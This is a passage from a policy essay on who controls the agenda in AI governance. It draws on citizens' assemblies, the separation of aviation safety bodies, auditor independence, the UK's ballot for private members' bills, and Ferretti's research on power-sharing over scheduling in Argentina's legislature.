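Neither case shows what officials would do with a recommendation they strongly disliked. Outside AI, French President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 2019–20 climate assembly "without filter," then rejected some and weakened others. Ireland's government did hold a referendum on abortion after an assembly recommended changing the law, and voters approved the change in 2018, but parliament had chosen the question.

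In the German-speaking region of Belgium, a permanent council of citizens chosen by lottery has picked the subjects for citizens' assemblies since 2019. The regional parliament has to debate the assemblies' recommendations and explain any refusal. A similar council for AI would limit companies' and governments' control over the agenda. Whoever picked the expert witnesses would still have influence, and so would any AI system that summarized the evidence.

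### Separating those who propose, assess and decide

Whoever drafts a proposal has a reason to hide its faults, so someone else should assess it. In US aviation, for example, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and recommends changes, while the Federal Aviation Administration makes the rules. Congress made the board fully independent of the Department of Transportation in the 1970s. The department must answer each recommendation within 90 days but may refuse it. The board can therefore put a matter on the agenda without deciding the result.

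AI companies could likewise let evaluators show directors the test results before a release. This could keep directors from approving a risk that the executives' recommendation hides, like the 20% risk in the earlier example. Anthropic's outside reviews may come too late for this.

An AI evaluator would need protection from the executives it might embarrass. Since 2002, US law has required a listed company's auditors to answer to a committee of independent directors, who hire them and set their pay. AI evaluators could have the same arrangement. It would protect them from the chief executive better than from the company as a whole, and it would help only if they could test the model themselves. If the evaluators worked for the government, officials could delay a company they wanted to punish.

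Published drafting records make it easier to see who changed a proposal. The Clean Air Act already requires the Environmental Protection Agency to publish the drafts of major air rules that it sends to the White House, along with other agencies' written comments. For AI-assisted drafting, a useful record would also include the model's name, its instructions, and any rejected options. Auditors could then rerun those instructions and check the output for slant, which they could not do if the agency disclosed only that staff "used AI."

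Officials who expect records to be published may bargain by phone instead, and companies may cite security to withhold business secrets. Separating the people who draft, assess and decide can also fail if they all rely on the same AI model.

### Would an open agenda cause chaos?

Leaders can fairly object that somebody has to choose which bills to debate, because the House can't debate them all. The House numbers its bills in order, and the data center bill, introduced in June 2026, was H.R. 9442, so members had by then introduced more than 9,400 bills in 18 months. Easier access to the agenda might also let majorities keep reopening settled questions, or let opponents of AI rules fill the calendar with distractions.

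A lottery can limit access to the agenda without letting a leader choose whose proposals are heard. Each year Britain's House of Commons draws 20 members by lottery and gives them priority for bills of their own. In 2024 Kim Leadbeater came first and chose assisted dying, which the government had not put on its own program. The Commons passed her bill in June 2025. Most bills from the lottery fail without the government's help, partly because opponents can talk until time runs out. The lottery is therefore better at getting a subject debated than at overcoming determined obstruction. A rule that barred members from reopening a decision for a year would limit cycles of repeated reversal, but it would also keep mistakes in place for that long.

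According to Ferretti's *Majority Dominance or Power-Sharing* (2010), parties in Argentina's Chamber of Deputies began sharing control of the schedule in 1963, when the Chamber gave large and small parties equal votes on its scheduling committee. She argues that the ruling party doubted it would keep its majority and wanted protection for when it lost. The rules were still in place nearly five decades later.

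Ferretti examined every law passed between 1983 and 2002. She judged parties' preferences by the committee reports they endorsed, because an opposition party may vote against a bill on the floor for show. The pattern fit a system in which both government and opposition could block bills that would make them worse off. Sharing control of the schedule therefore didn't make the legislature unworkable, which is evidence against the fear that it causes chaos. But a shared power to block bills protects the default.

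In the five-member body, if Members 1 and 9 could each keep bills off the schedule, no default between 1 and 9 could change. Even with a default of 0, Member 1 would block a move to 5. A minority that wants new AI rules needs a right to force votes rather than a right to prevent them.

Shared blocking can also strengthen the executive. Argentina's presidents can sometimes make law by decree, and Ferretti found that opposition parties lost more often on the president's own bills, when the threat of a decree was most credible. If a president could impose an 8, Member 1 would stop blocking the 5. American presidents have less power to make law by decree, but Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws after Congress had twice left preemption out of larger bills.
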